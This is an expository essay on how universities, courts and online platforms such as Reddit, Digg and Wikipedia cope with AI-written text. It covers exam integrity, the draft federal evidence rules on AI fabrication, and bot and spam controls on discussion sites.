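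Before ChatGPT, students who did well on supervised exams mostly did well on unsupervised ones too. In *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, Chan and Ahn (2023) used the sudden move online in spring 2020 to compare about 2,000 students' marks on both kinds of exam in 18 courses at an American university. The average correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.59. If universities repeated the comparison now, a much lower correlation would suggest that AI has made unsupervised marks much less reliable.

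Timed exams mainly disadvantage students who write slowly. Suppose one student writes 15 words a minute and another, working in a second language, writes 10. In two hours the first can write 1,800 words and the second 1,200. With 25% more time the second student could write 1,500, and she would need 50% more to catch up. Lodge and colleagues warn that universities may fall back on timed exams because they are familiar, and that this would worsen existing inequities and narrow what students learn to do. A two-hour exam also can't test whether a student can research a question for a month and change her mind about it.

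### Oral defence

A student can also write an essay at home and then answer questions about it. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that deans are trying this again. An examiner can ask why the student rejected another explanation, or change one of the facts and see whether the student can adapt the argument. A student who can defend the essay under questioning has at least learned the material, even if they did so by studying an AI essay closely, but the defence doesn't show that they can write.

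The difficulty with questioning students about their essays is the time it takes. For 300 students at 15 minutes each, one examiner needs 75 hours per assignment, or about two working weeks. Adding a second examiner to guard against bias doubles the total to 150 hours. A university could instead question a random fifth of the class on each assignment, which would take one examiner 15 hours. A student who hands in five AI-written essays would then have a 67% chance of being questioned at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

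Oral and written marks aren't quite equivalent. In *Oral versus written assessments* (2012), Huxham, Campbell and Westwood randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or on paper. Those who answered aloud got significantly higher marks. Speaking may show knowledge better, or examiners may be more generous face to face. The researchers found no sign that the oral test disadvantaged any particular group, but a class that size would include perhaps one student with a stammer, too few to show whether oral tests disadvantage students who stammer.

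Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, argues that such students will suffer. About 1% of adults stammer, and marking schemes often reward "confident delivery" or quick answers. Extra time doesn't help someone whose speech blocks under pressure. Hurst doesn't measure the effect on marks, but schools would lose nothing by taking fluency out of the marking scheme, as he recommends. He also suggests a recorded presentation followed by written questions. This is easier on the student but much less secure, because a model could write both the script and the answers. Sydney classifies recorded presentations as open assessments for this or a similar reason.

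### Grading the process

Teachers can also give marks for the outline, the drafts, and the student's account of what changed and why. TEQSA's latest guidance, *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future* (2026), favors this approach. It cites a 2023 study by Mladen Raković and colleagues, in which students' patterns of planning, re-reading and elaboration helped predict the quality of their writing. A teacher who sees that a student never plans can help, but may not notice the problem from the finished essay alone.

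But that study concerned learning, and it doesn't show that teachers can use the same records to catch cheats, who can fake them. One student Kumar accused sent a ChatGPT log that began with a supposed first draft of the essay, but the log showed that the conversation had started after the accusation. TEQSA says that records of the process aren't foolproof and that universities still need secure assessment. Reading the records for a class of 300 would also take 50 hours, at 10 minutes per student.

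### Allowing AI and raising the standard

If schools let students use AI, nobody has to police it, and students practise a skill employers may want. A lecturer could ask for a better essay than before, with more sources and every claim checked, and deduct marks for anything the model made up.

It is hard to decide what the mark measures. Suppose a model working alone earns 70 out of 100 on an assignment, and the best student using it earns 80. The differences between students' own contributions then have to fit into 10 marks, and a student who contributes nothing still gets 70. The lecturer can set a harder task, but would have to do so again when a better model appears. Students with better tools would also have an advantage, so Sydney tells lecturers never to require paid ones. This approach seems best suited to large projects late in a degree, after students have shown under supervision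 that they know the basics.

### Whether unsupervised writing should still count

Supporters of secure assessment don't usually want to abolish essays, but they hold that a university shouldn't award a degree for work the student may not have done. *The off-ramp*, a critique of the two-lane approach, objects that open tasks then become mere practice, because only secure tasks can justify the degree. It argues that this will undo progress in including disabled students, many of whom do better with flexible deadlines and their own equipment.

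Others defend coursework for what it teaches. In *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, Rust (2026) fears that academics will use the English regulator's report as an excuse to undo decades of reform, though the report mentions "traditional" exams only once. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, told Times Higher Education that a general return to in-person assessment would be a poor test of students' skills (*Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026).

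Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at Berkeley, now treats homework in his course as practice rather than evidence of learning. He gives credit for handing it in on time, whether or not the answers are right. Greenwood reports that he thinks grading for correctness rewards students for using AI and penalizes honesty. Borcherds calls his current approach "not a very good system" but doesn't know a better one. Students can still get full credit for pasting in AI answers, but they gain less by doing so because wrong answers earn the same credit.

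There is decent evidence that writing helps people learn. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, pooled 56 experiments on schoolchildren and found that writing about a subject raised test scores by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. There is also evidence that students lose the benefit if AI does the work. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

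Neither study shows what happens when a university assigns long essays and doesn't police them. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning course sections to one of three conditions for a year:

1. Students write long essays at home for a mark.
2. They write the same essays for completion credit only.
3. They write no long essays and spend the time preparing for supervised exams.

Everyone would then write a long argument on a new question, with sources provided, over several supervised days without AI. Markers wouldn't know which condition a student came from. The researchers would need about 400 students per condition to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations if they could assign students individually. Assigning whole sections of 25 might take 880 students, or about 35 sections, per condition, because classmates tend to resemble each other.

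If students in the first two conditions wrote no better than those who had only prepared for exams, universities would have little reason to keep assigning unpoliced essays. If they wrote clearly better, universities should keep the essays even though some students cheat. Comparing the first two conditions would show whether the essays should carry marks.

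## Whether courts can authenticate disputed writing

Some students accused of handing in AI work have taken their schools to court, where a judge may have to decide whether a detector's score can count against someone. Courts also have to decide whether disputed letters and messages are genuine, a problem older than AI. A detector is little help with that, because the court needs to know who sent the message, not whether AI wrote it. A man who sends a threat drafted by a chatbot has still made the threat, and an enemy could forge one in his name by typing it by hand.

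### What it takes to get an email before a jury

In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether a document is authentic, meaning that it is what the side offering it says it is. That side needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the document genuine, even if the judge is not convinced, and the jury then decides. The rule's examples of such evidence include testimony from someone who knows the document, and distinctive features such as its contents and style, taken together with the circumstances.

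Lawyers often authenticate messages by pointing to a nickname, a habitual misspelling, or a detail that only the supposed author would know. A model given a few dozen of someone's emails can imitate the misspelling. The private detail is harder to fake, but in a dispute between two people who know each other, the recipient usually knows the same details as the supposed sender.

New York's highest court raised a similar worry about video in February 2026. In Matter of M.S., it held 4–3 that a family court should not have accepted videos just because they showed the right furniture in the right rooms. The majority reasoned that most fabricated videos are built from real details, which can also be true of forged emails.

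### A threatening email

Suppose a tenant gives the court a printed email in which her landlord threatens to put her belongings on the street unless she drops a complaint. He says he never sent it. The email contains phrases he often uses and mentions a conversation they had on the stairs.

Suppose also that the judge initially thinks the email is equally likely to be genuine or forged. Before chatbots, perhaps 90% of genuine emails and 5% of forgeries would have matched his style this closely. The match would have raised the probability that the email is genuine from 50% to 90 / (90 + 5), or about 95%. If a model can make 90% of forgeries match as closely, the probability stays at 50%. The match might still be enough to authenticate the email under Rule 901, because a reasonable jury could find it persuasive.

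Other evidence keeps its value however well AI writes. If the landlord's email provider has a record of his account sending her a message at that minute, and this would be true of 95% of genuine emails but only 2% of forgeries, the probability rises to 95 / 97, or about 98%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the tenant's lawyer should look beyond the wording:

1. The tenant's account should hold the original message, with a list of the servers that handled it. Many providers also add a digital signature, which shows that the message passed through their system unaltered.
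2. The provider's logs may show which network address the sender used.
3. The landlord's phone and computer may hold a sent copy, a draft or a backup.
4. A witness may have heard him talk about the email, or he may have turned up the next morning and done what it threatened.

In an article included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, the forensic examiner Lars Daniel recommends examining the device instead of the file. He gives the example of a screenshot of a threatening message. If the phone's message database, notifications and backups contain no matching entry, that is a strong sign that somebody fabricated the screenshot.

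These records connect the email to an account, but not necessarily to the landlord, whose son may know the password. Logs can help show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that its content was true to begin with. Canada's judges have recently been told to keep this distinction in mind. A tenant who has only a screenshot from a phone she has since lost may be unable to prove that a real threat is authentic.

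### The liar's dividend

The landlord may also be lying. If he did send the email, he can point out that anybody could have produced it with a chatbot. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". It becomes easier to dismiss real evidence as fake as people learn more about convincing fakes.

American judges can already limit unsupported arguments that evidence is fake. In United States v. Peterson, a criminal case, the trial judge refused to let the defense show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message. A federal appeals court upheld that refusal because the defense had nothing to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case. But judges don't always stop such arguments. In a recent Iowa abuse case, State v. Amyda, the defendant told the jury without any supporting evidence that a video of him was a deepfake, a realistic fake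 made with AI.

A baseless claim can also take a lot of work to answer. A man who had sued a Las Vegas casino said that its footage contained speech he never uttered. He offered as evidence his own belief and a jolt of 2.44 seconds in the recording. In response, the police supplied a sworn statement from a systems administrator, the casino's owner supplied a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage.

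### Two draft rules

The advisory committee has drafted two new rules on AI evidence. One of them, Rule 901(c), covers fakes that someone presents as genuine. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the current draft, which has two steps. A party who claims that AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the other side must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The first step is meant to keep parties from benefiting by falsely dismissing genuine evidence as fake, and the second sets a higher standard than the existing Rule 901. The draft's definition of generative AI expressly includes text.

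Rule 707 deals with output that is known to come from AI. When an expert witness uses a program to reach a conclusion, Rule 702 already requires the method to be reliable. But a party could try to avoid that test by submitting the program's result without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program. Rule 707 would apply the same test to that result.

The table shows how the rules would divide up the landlord's case.

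| What a party offers | Rule | What that party must show |
|---|---|---|
| The email | 901, in force | Enough for a jury to find that the landlord sent it |
| The email, after he produces real evidence that AI fabricated it | 901(c), draft | That it is more likely than not authentic |
| An expert who analyzed the email with a detector | 702, in force | That the method is more likely than not reliable |
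| A printout of the detector's score, without an expert | 707, draft | The same, which would ordinarily take an expert anyway |

Neither rule is close to taking effect. The judiciary published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, with comments due by February 16, 2026. Of the 59 written comments submitted on time, 3 supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the original phrase "machine-generated evidence" covered too much. On May 7 the committee narrowed the rule to AI and added a notice requirement, but chose to study it further instead of publishing it again. It reported this to its parent committee's June meeting.

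Rule 901(c) has never been published for comment. Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explained that the committee was holding it back because it wasn't convinced that deepfakes often reached federal courts or that judges needed a new rule to handle them. A symposium scheduled for October 2026 was to consider whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

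### Whether anyone could pass the first step

In May, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked the committee how anyone could produce the evidence of fabrication that Rule 901(c) requires if fakes made with generative AI are undetectable. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, acknowledged the difficulty but said that other signs could be enough, such as which device an item came from or whether it fits with the genuine items around it.

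If no one can tell from the wording whether AI wrote a message, the landlord will have to show other evidence, such as a missing log entry. He might get it by demanding the tenant's phone during the exchange of evidence before trial, if he can afford an examiner.

The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, worried instead that the first step might be too easy, because a defendant could just swear that he isn't the person in a video. Capra replied that a bare claim wouldn't do, because the judge would have to find the statement sufficient. If judges accepted a sworn denial as enough, almost anyone could force the other side to prove that an email is authentic. Requiring more would leave an innocent man who can't get access to the forger's devices with no more protection than he has today.

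The second step would keep out some forgeries, but it would also keep out genuine messages whose recipients kept poor records. The tenant with the lost phone could get her screenshot before a jury under Rule 901 by testifying that he sent the message. Under the draft, her testimony would not ordinarily be enough once he had produced some evidence of forgery.

### Canada's approach

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province is preparing its own rules for civil cases. Under the draft, a party that openly relies on AI output may have to identify the system, its training data and its inputs, and show that the output is reliable. If a court finds that material is AI-generated and undisclosed, it would presume the material inadmissible. A committee has sent the draft to the attorney general, and its chair expected revised wording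 in November.

Ontario's presumption depends on whether AI made the material, while the American draft depends on whether the material is authentic. The two tests give nearly the same result for a faked video but can conflict for text. If the landlord really sent the threatening email but had a chatbot write it, the email is authentic, yet a literal reading of the presumption could exclude it. A court would also have to establish that AI wrote the email, which it couldn't do from the wording if attribution is impossible. The final text may exempt messages that a real person sent.

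The Canadian Judicial Council released federal guidance for judges on October 20, 2026, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). The guidance does not change the law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), a criminal lawyer's summary, reports that a claim of fakery needs support such as unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history or a motive to fabricate. Under the guidance, affidavits and witness statements that AI helped to draft remain the evidence of the person who adopts them, so the judge should check whether that person can explain the factual basis of each statement and separate what they know from what the software wrote.

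### A detector as an expert witness

A detector's score is presented as specialized knowledge, so courts can fairly hold it to the standard for expert evidence. American federal judges consider whether a method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The draft note to Rule 707 adds criteria suited to software, including whether an independent party has evaluated the system, whether the tests resemble the case, and whether others can reproduce the result.

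The best detectors would do well on some of these. Independent researchers have measured very low false positive rates for them on unedited English text. Nobody can fully explain why a detector gives a particular score, but the draft note would allow validation studies showing a low error rate to make up for that.

Other criteria for admitting a detector's result are harder to meet. An error rate applies to only one version of one product, and the low rates mostly come from tests on text written before ChatGPT. If the company has since updated its detector, the other side may be unable to reproduce the original score. General acceptance is also doubtful, since specialists still disagree about what counts as AI text. An expert might persuade a judge to admit a Pangram result on a long, unedited English essay, but would have a much harder time with a short answer or a polished draft. Even if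 the result were admitted, the judge would need some idea of the base rate of AI-written text to decide how much weight to give it.

Canadian judges have been told to treat a deepfake detector's result only as an aid, and to expect expert evidence on the detector's method and error rates. Lee says the guidance considers these detectors useful for screening but not for a conclusive decision. Maura Grossman is co-leading a two-year Canadian project to build a free detection tool for courts that has several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) reports that she has tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

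### What happens when accused students sue

The rules of evidence don't bind a school's disciplinary panel, so a panel may consider an AI-detector score that a trial judge would exclude. If a student sues, the court usually reviews how the school reached its decision and doesn't decide for itself who wrote the essay.

In Newby v. Adelphi, decided on January 28, 2026, a New York state court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had disciplined over a paper that Turnitin flagged as AI-written. In such cases, New York courts consider whether the university substantially followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its finding. The judge found that Adelphi's decision had no valid basis. The ruling covers what Adelphi could do on the evidence it had, not how reliable detectors are in general.

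The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after his examiners found his answers on a written exam unlike his earlier work and similar to ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Yang challenged the expulsion, and a court upheld it in February 2026. The university had held a hearing and had more evidence than a detector score. But the examiners' comparison still relied on wording, and such comparisons will be weaker evidence if models come to write more like individual students.

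In a case about a high school in Hingham, Massachusetts, the school had stronger evidence than a detector result that a student had used AI on a history project. The student's parents asked a federal court to order the school to change his grade and remove the penalty. Turnitin had flagged the work, but the school also had its revision history, which showed large pasted passages and about 52 minutes of work, compared with seven to nine hours for classmates. Some of the books the project cited didn't exist. The school could have made most of its case without a detector. In November 2024 the judge refused the order, finding that the parents were unlikely to win.

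Suits over similar accusations at Yale, in Michigan and in Palo Alto, California, are still pending. The Yale case may again be decided on procedure. GPTZero had flagged the student's exam, but the business school suspended him for a year because it found that he had not been forthcoming with the inquiry that followed.

In England, students can take a complaint to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, after exhausting their university's process. The ombudsman doesn't re-examine academic judgment. Its rulings in cases about AI have depended on whether the university explained its evidence, gave the student a fair chance to answer, and considered that answer along with drafts or other records.

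Schools can therefore still punish cheating without a reliable detector if they gather other evidence and hold a proper hearing. If a school does both and still punishes an innocent student, the student is much less likely to win in court, because a court that reviews only the procedure won't correct the mistake.

### New rules or the existing ones

Debate over new rules began when there were hardly any relevant cases. In a November 2025 memo cited in a witness statement published by U.S. Courts (2026), the reporter had found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence. By April 2026 Capra wrote that this was "no longer the case" and listed several, including Matter of M.S. and Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California suit that a judge dismissed because the plaintiffs submitted fake videos. Nearly all the disputes concerned audio or video.

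Supporters of the existing rules point out that judges have long dealt with forged letters and signatures, and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. The law professor Ed Cheng argues that once jurors know anyone can fake a recording, they will stop trusting a recording in itself and rely on whoever vouches for it. By this argument, a typed letter should need no new rule, because text has always been easy to fake.

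Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for years before they adjust, and that general distrust would extend to genuine evidence as well as fake. He also notes that the rulemaking process is slow. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

The best available count weakly supports waiting to amend the rules. Of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey, 15 (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Furman reports that a narrow majority of those who hadn't encountered one still wanted the rules amended. The survey could count only fakes that somebody had challenged, and a person shown a convincing forged email may simply deny writing it, without claiming it is a deepfake. Judge Erica Yew of California suspects that AI fakes are much more common than public reports suggest,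 and she knows of no place where courts can record them.

A better count would start from closed cases in which someone denied sending a message. Researchers could sample 600 of them, obtain the providers' logs and have examiners check the devices. If they found no forged messages, the true rate of forgery in such cases would be below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence, and there would be little reason to change the rules. If 30 forgeries had reached a jury and judges applying Rule 901(c) to the same files would have stopped 20 of them, the case for the rule would depend on how many genuine messages those judges would also have excluded. It would be strong if they excluded 5 and weak if they excluded 50.

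Some of those cases would have no surviving records, and a higher standard matters most in them. To study such cases, researchers could stage hearings over messages whose origin they know, give the judges only screenshots and testimony, and compare how many forgeries and how many genuine messages the judges admit under each rule.

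## Whether platforms need to know that a writer is human

An online platform has to make decisions about text in bulk, while a court can spend days on one disputed email. Users of Reddit, a site of discussion forums run mostly by volunteers, wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, according to Reddit. If nobody can tell which ones an AI wrote, whether that matters depends on what readers want from them.

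### Volume and authorship

Someone who looks up a restaurant's rating wants to know how real diners rated it, whether or not they wrote their own reviews. Suppose 40 diners give the restaurant an average of three stars, and the owner adds 20 five-star reviews from fake accounts. The average rises to about 3.7, whether the owner types the reviews by hand or generates them with a chatbot. If the owner adds no reviews and 20 of the real diners have a chatbot write up their visits, the average stays at three.

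The owner's fake reviews do harm because one person is counted as 20. Chatbots make this easier, since the owner no longer has to think of 20 different ways to praise the soup. The diners who use a chatbot can do a different kind of harm, because the model writes the text. If it adds a dessert that the diner never ordered, the review misleads readers who wanted a first-hand account, even though the diner's rating is genuine.

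Ho (2025) reports that researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used several accounts to post AI-written comments on changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. Their instructions allowed the model to make up a persona with past experiences. The programmer Simon Willison called it "abhorrent" that an invented anecdote might have influenced his opinion. He also doubted that the study compared AI with people fairly, since debaters who are allowed to invent a life story could have an advantage over those who aren't. People also invent life stories online. A rule against this would cover both people and AI, but moderators could rarely enforce it against either.

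Both kinds of harm take up volunteers' time. Reddit's moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and software handled 68.6% of those removals. People handled the rest, about 138,000 a day. At ten seconds each, that would take about 380 hours of unpaid work a day, though many of the posts were merely off-topic or badly formatted.

Advertisers care mostly about how many people see their ads. A person who posts AI text still sees them, but a bot doesn't. Advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). But Reddit also sells marketers an analysis of what its users think about products, which requires the opinions to be real too.

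### Reddit checks accounts, not prose

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a policy on bots on March 25, 2026. Automated accounts that follow the rules get an "[App]" label. The label has appeared on their profiles since March 31, with one version for software built on Reddit's own platform and another for everything else, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit still removes an average of 100,000 harmful bots and spam accounts a day. It also plans to make suspected bots easier to report, and may count a comment that calls another user a bot as a report.

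Reddit requires only accounts that behave suspiciously to show that a person is behind them. One signal is how fast an account writes or posts, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, expects these checks to be rare, and Reddit may restrict an account that can't pass. The announcement, reproduced on Reddit's *r/RDDT* (2026), compares three methods of verification.

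| Method | What passing it shows | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, a cryptographic key that the user unlocks on a device | "A human probably did something" | One person can pass for many accounts |
| Outside biometric service, such as World ID | A distinct person, without a name | Users must trust the service, and people can rent out their credentials |
| Outside check of government ID | A documented identity, which Reddit itself never sees | Reddit considers it the least private and least secure, and uses it only where the law requires |

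Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID to verify that some accounts were run by humans, and was only considering World ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. These first checks can't stop a patient operator with a hundred accounts, who can unlock each one by hand.

Reddit CEO Steve Huffman finds AI-written posts annoying but expects them to be "part of how people will communicate in the future", so Reddit has no sitewide rule against them, though individual forums can make their own. Reddit later clarified that its rules forbid using scripts or AI agents to create accounts, but they allow a single labeled bot to post.

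Many users objected to the checks. According to PPC Land (2026), a site about online advertising, some feared that Reddit would wrongly flag real people and ask them for biometric data, and that hostile users would report people they disagreed with to trigger a check. One user had lost an Instagram account that way and couldn't get it back even after sending videos of herself.

### What has happened since

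Reddit's published figures don't show whether its policy works. Reddit had long been making 100,000 removals a day when Huffman announced the policy. In June he said that Reddit blocks up to 23 million views of spam a day and revokes nearly 2 million fake votes (PPC Land, 2026). In July the company said that its improved systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports the fall as relative to a year earlier, while Chen's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports it as relative to the previous three months. The new checks can hardly have caused the fall, because the quarter ended six days after Huffman announced the policy. Counts of caught spam also leave out the spam that Reddit missed.

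Marketers have a growing reason to get past the filters. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) cites an analysis in which Reddit appeared in 5.5% of Google's AI-written search summaries, more than any other source. A brand that plants a favorable post may therefore reach people who never visit Reddit. Novaknown, a small opinion site, estimates from advertised prices that 20 votes bought at 2 cents each are enough to lift a post into the range that chatbots quote, though Reddit may revoke some of them.

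Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM does this kind of work, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day. Reddit has since removed some of those posts, but she keeps posting so that chatbots have new material to cite when the old disappears. Some of her clients have also created their own forums, where they are the moderators. Checking that users are human wouldn't stop any of this, because real people run the accounts.

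### Why Digg closed

Digg, an early rival of Reddit, relaunched with open sign-up after its founder Kevin Rose and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it in 2025. The open beta began on January 14, 2026, and closed two months later, according to TechSpot (2026). Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in a closing memo that spammers had noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links from the site, as quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026). Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside vendors, but couldn't keep up.

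Mezzell said that a community platform loses its foundation when its votes and comments can't be trusted. According to the Daily Dot, he also blamed the "gravitational pull" of bigger sites, so bots may not have been the only problem. A new forum with few real users is easier for bots to flood and harder to sustain.

Digg spent several months in paid early access before its open beta, according to PC Gamer (2026). The flood of spam came when entry became free. This suggests that even a small fee deters spammers, but they also had less to gain from the site while it was small and closed.

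Digg returned in May as a news aggregator that follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. The new site chooses its sources in advance instead of counting strangers' votes, so it doesn't need to check whether voters are human.

### Places that live on open contribution

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, closed to submissions on February 20, 2023, and reopened the next month. It had received about 700 ordinary stories and 500 machine-written ones that February. Its editor, Neil Clarke, considered detectors unreliable and rejected a submission fee because it would shut out too many real writers. He could recognize the machine-written stories because they were bad. If they had been as good as the others, he would still have had about 1,200 stories to read instead of 700.

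In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual week of discussion if someone had plainly pasted in chatbot output without reading it. The signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user and references that don't exist. In March 2026, the editors banned using a language model to generate or rewrite article text, except for light copyediting of one's own writing and for translation. The ban is hard to enforce against careful users, and under the rule, style alone isn't enough to sanction an editor. Editors still have to check whether the sources support the text, as they would for a human contributor.

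Other projects have changed what they accept or reward. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. Moderators had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports were genuine. Neither rule requires anyone to judge whether a human wrote a submission. But an unknown researcher with a good survey must now wait for peer review before posting it on arXiv, and people who find real flaws in curl are no longer paid for reporting them.

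### Making abuse expensive

Platforms have several older tools that work without attribution. Each can be evaded, and each puts a burden on some honest people.

| Tool | What it makes harder | A way around it | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting limit | Flooding a site from one account | Opening more accounts | Prolific contributors |
| Refundable deposit | Using accounts that will soon be banned | Behaving well until the refund | People with little money or no bank card |
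| Reputation earned over time | Using new accounts | Buying an old account, or having an AI post harmlessly for months | Newcomers |
| Invitation by a member | Mass sign-ups | Finding one careless member | People who know nobody on the site |
| Ranking by source | Getting an unknown site read | Posting on a trusted site | New writers and small publishers |

The tools work better in combination. A limit of five posts a day still lets someone with 10,000 free accounts post 50,000 times a day. The limit is much more effective if every account also needs a deposit or a year's history. When Reddit let users hide their posting history, moderators reported that bot farms were using the feature to avoid notice. One moderator proposed restricting it to accounts at least a year old, to raise "the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms."

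A deposit can make spamming unprofitable if the site bans enough accounts before returning the money. Suppose a spammer pays 10 cents to open an account and earns a dollar from it, whether or not the site later bans it. The profit on 10,000 accounts is $9,000. Now suppose the site asks for a $5 deposit per account and returns it after 90 days unless it has banned the account. The spammer has to put up $50,000. If the site bans half the accounts in time, the spammer forfeits $25,000 and loses $16,000 overall. If it bans only a tenth, the spammer forfeits $5,000 and still makes $4,000. The spammer breaks even at a ban rate of 18%, because the average forfeit is then 90 cents per account, the same as the profit without a deposit.

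A deposit therefore makes good moderation more effective but can't replace it. Like a personhood credential, it also does little against a small campaign, since the deposits for ten accounts total only $50, most of which the operator will probably get back.

A $5 deposit is 16 minutes' pay for an office worker who earns $150 a day, but for someone who lives on $3 a day it is more than a day and a half's income, locked up for three months. If the site wrongly bans one honest member in a hundred, honest members lose an average of 5 cents each, but the poorer user still needs to have the $5 first. The site could offer an alternative, such as a month of posting no more than once a day. Spammers could choose that too, but each of their accounts would earn almost nothing for that month.

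### AI pages in search answers

Ranking by source matters more now that many people read an AI's summary instead of the pages behind it. Allaham and Diakopoulos audited the sources of four AI search engines in 2026. They entered 712 real English-language questions about politics, health and the environment into each, after removing questions about other countries. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154, and Pangram labeled 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-generated or likely AI-generated.

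| Search engine | Different pages cited | Approximate share labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 7% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 9% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 15% |
| Copilot | 6,007 | 28% |

The shares for individual engines are probably too low, because their denominators include cited pages that the researchers couldn't read. The overall figure may also be too low. If Pangram missed about 30% of the AI pages, as it may have in the same researchers' trial on news sites, the true share would be about 23% instead of 16%.

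Nearly all the AI pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited sites, including Wikipedia, Reddit and several government and scientific sites, received 24% of all citations but supplied 3% of the AI pages. An engine that favored well-known sites would cite much less AI text without running a detector. It would also leave out many small sites written by people, and give marketers more reason to plant posts on the big ones.

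The audit didn't test whether the AI pages were wrong. One of the sites that supplied the most pages was factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says that it isn't perfect. A reader who sees it cited may mistake another model's summary for independent confirmation. The engine could fix this by following the page's references to the original sources, whether a human or an AI wrote the page.

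### Proof at the door or rules inside

People who want platforms to require proof of humanity at sign-up can point to Digg, which banned tens of thousands of accounts and still failed to control bots. When moderators act only after an account has posted, every new account can publish a few posts before it is banned, and AI agents can create accounts faster than volunteers can review them. A personhood credential would limit how many accounts one person could open, and would stop a banned user from simply opening another. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, thinks the internet needs something like World ID, though Reddit doesn't require it.

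Some people would rather platforms police conduct than verify that users are human. They argue that verified humans can still spam, lie and sell votes, as Reddit's marketers do, and that labeled bots can be useful. They would apply the same limits and penalties to everyone, and people could join without proving they are human.

That freedom matters most to people with something to fear. Huffman argues that pseudonyms can make people safer and more honest, for example when they ask about an illness or an abusive partner. Governments do try to identify pseudonymous users. Roth (2026), in *Reddit*, cites a New York Times report that the US Department of Homeland Security had sent "hundreds" of subpoenas to Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta for the names and contact details behind accounts that track or criticize ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In the second half of 2025, Reddit received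 1,223 government requests for account information worldwide and disclosed something in 861 cases, but it can't disclose names it never collected.

A well-designed credential could prove to Reddit that a user is human without revealing their name. But a frightened user has to trust that the design is sound and that no later law will change it, and may decide not to post. Requiring this proof is easiest to justify where the number of participants matters, as in a public consultation or a vote on a site's rules. It is harder to justify in a support forum, where a useful answer is valuable whoever wrote it and ten fake members do limited damage.

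For general discussion sites, the choice depends on how much manipulation each approach prevents and how many honest people it drives away. The number of views an attacker can buy for a fixed sum is a better measure of manipulation than the number of banned accounts. A platform could randomly assign 200 willing forums either to require a personhood credential or to rely on limits and moderation. It would then give independent testers $1,000 per forum to promote harmless planted posts by any legal means, including renting credentials. The moderators, unlike those of changemyview, would agree in advance, but they wouldn't know which posts were planted.

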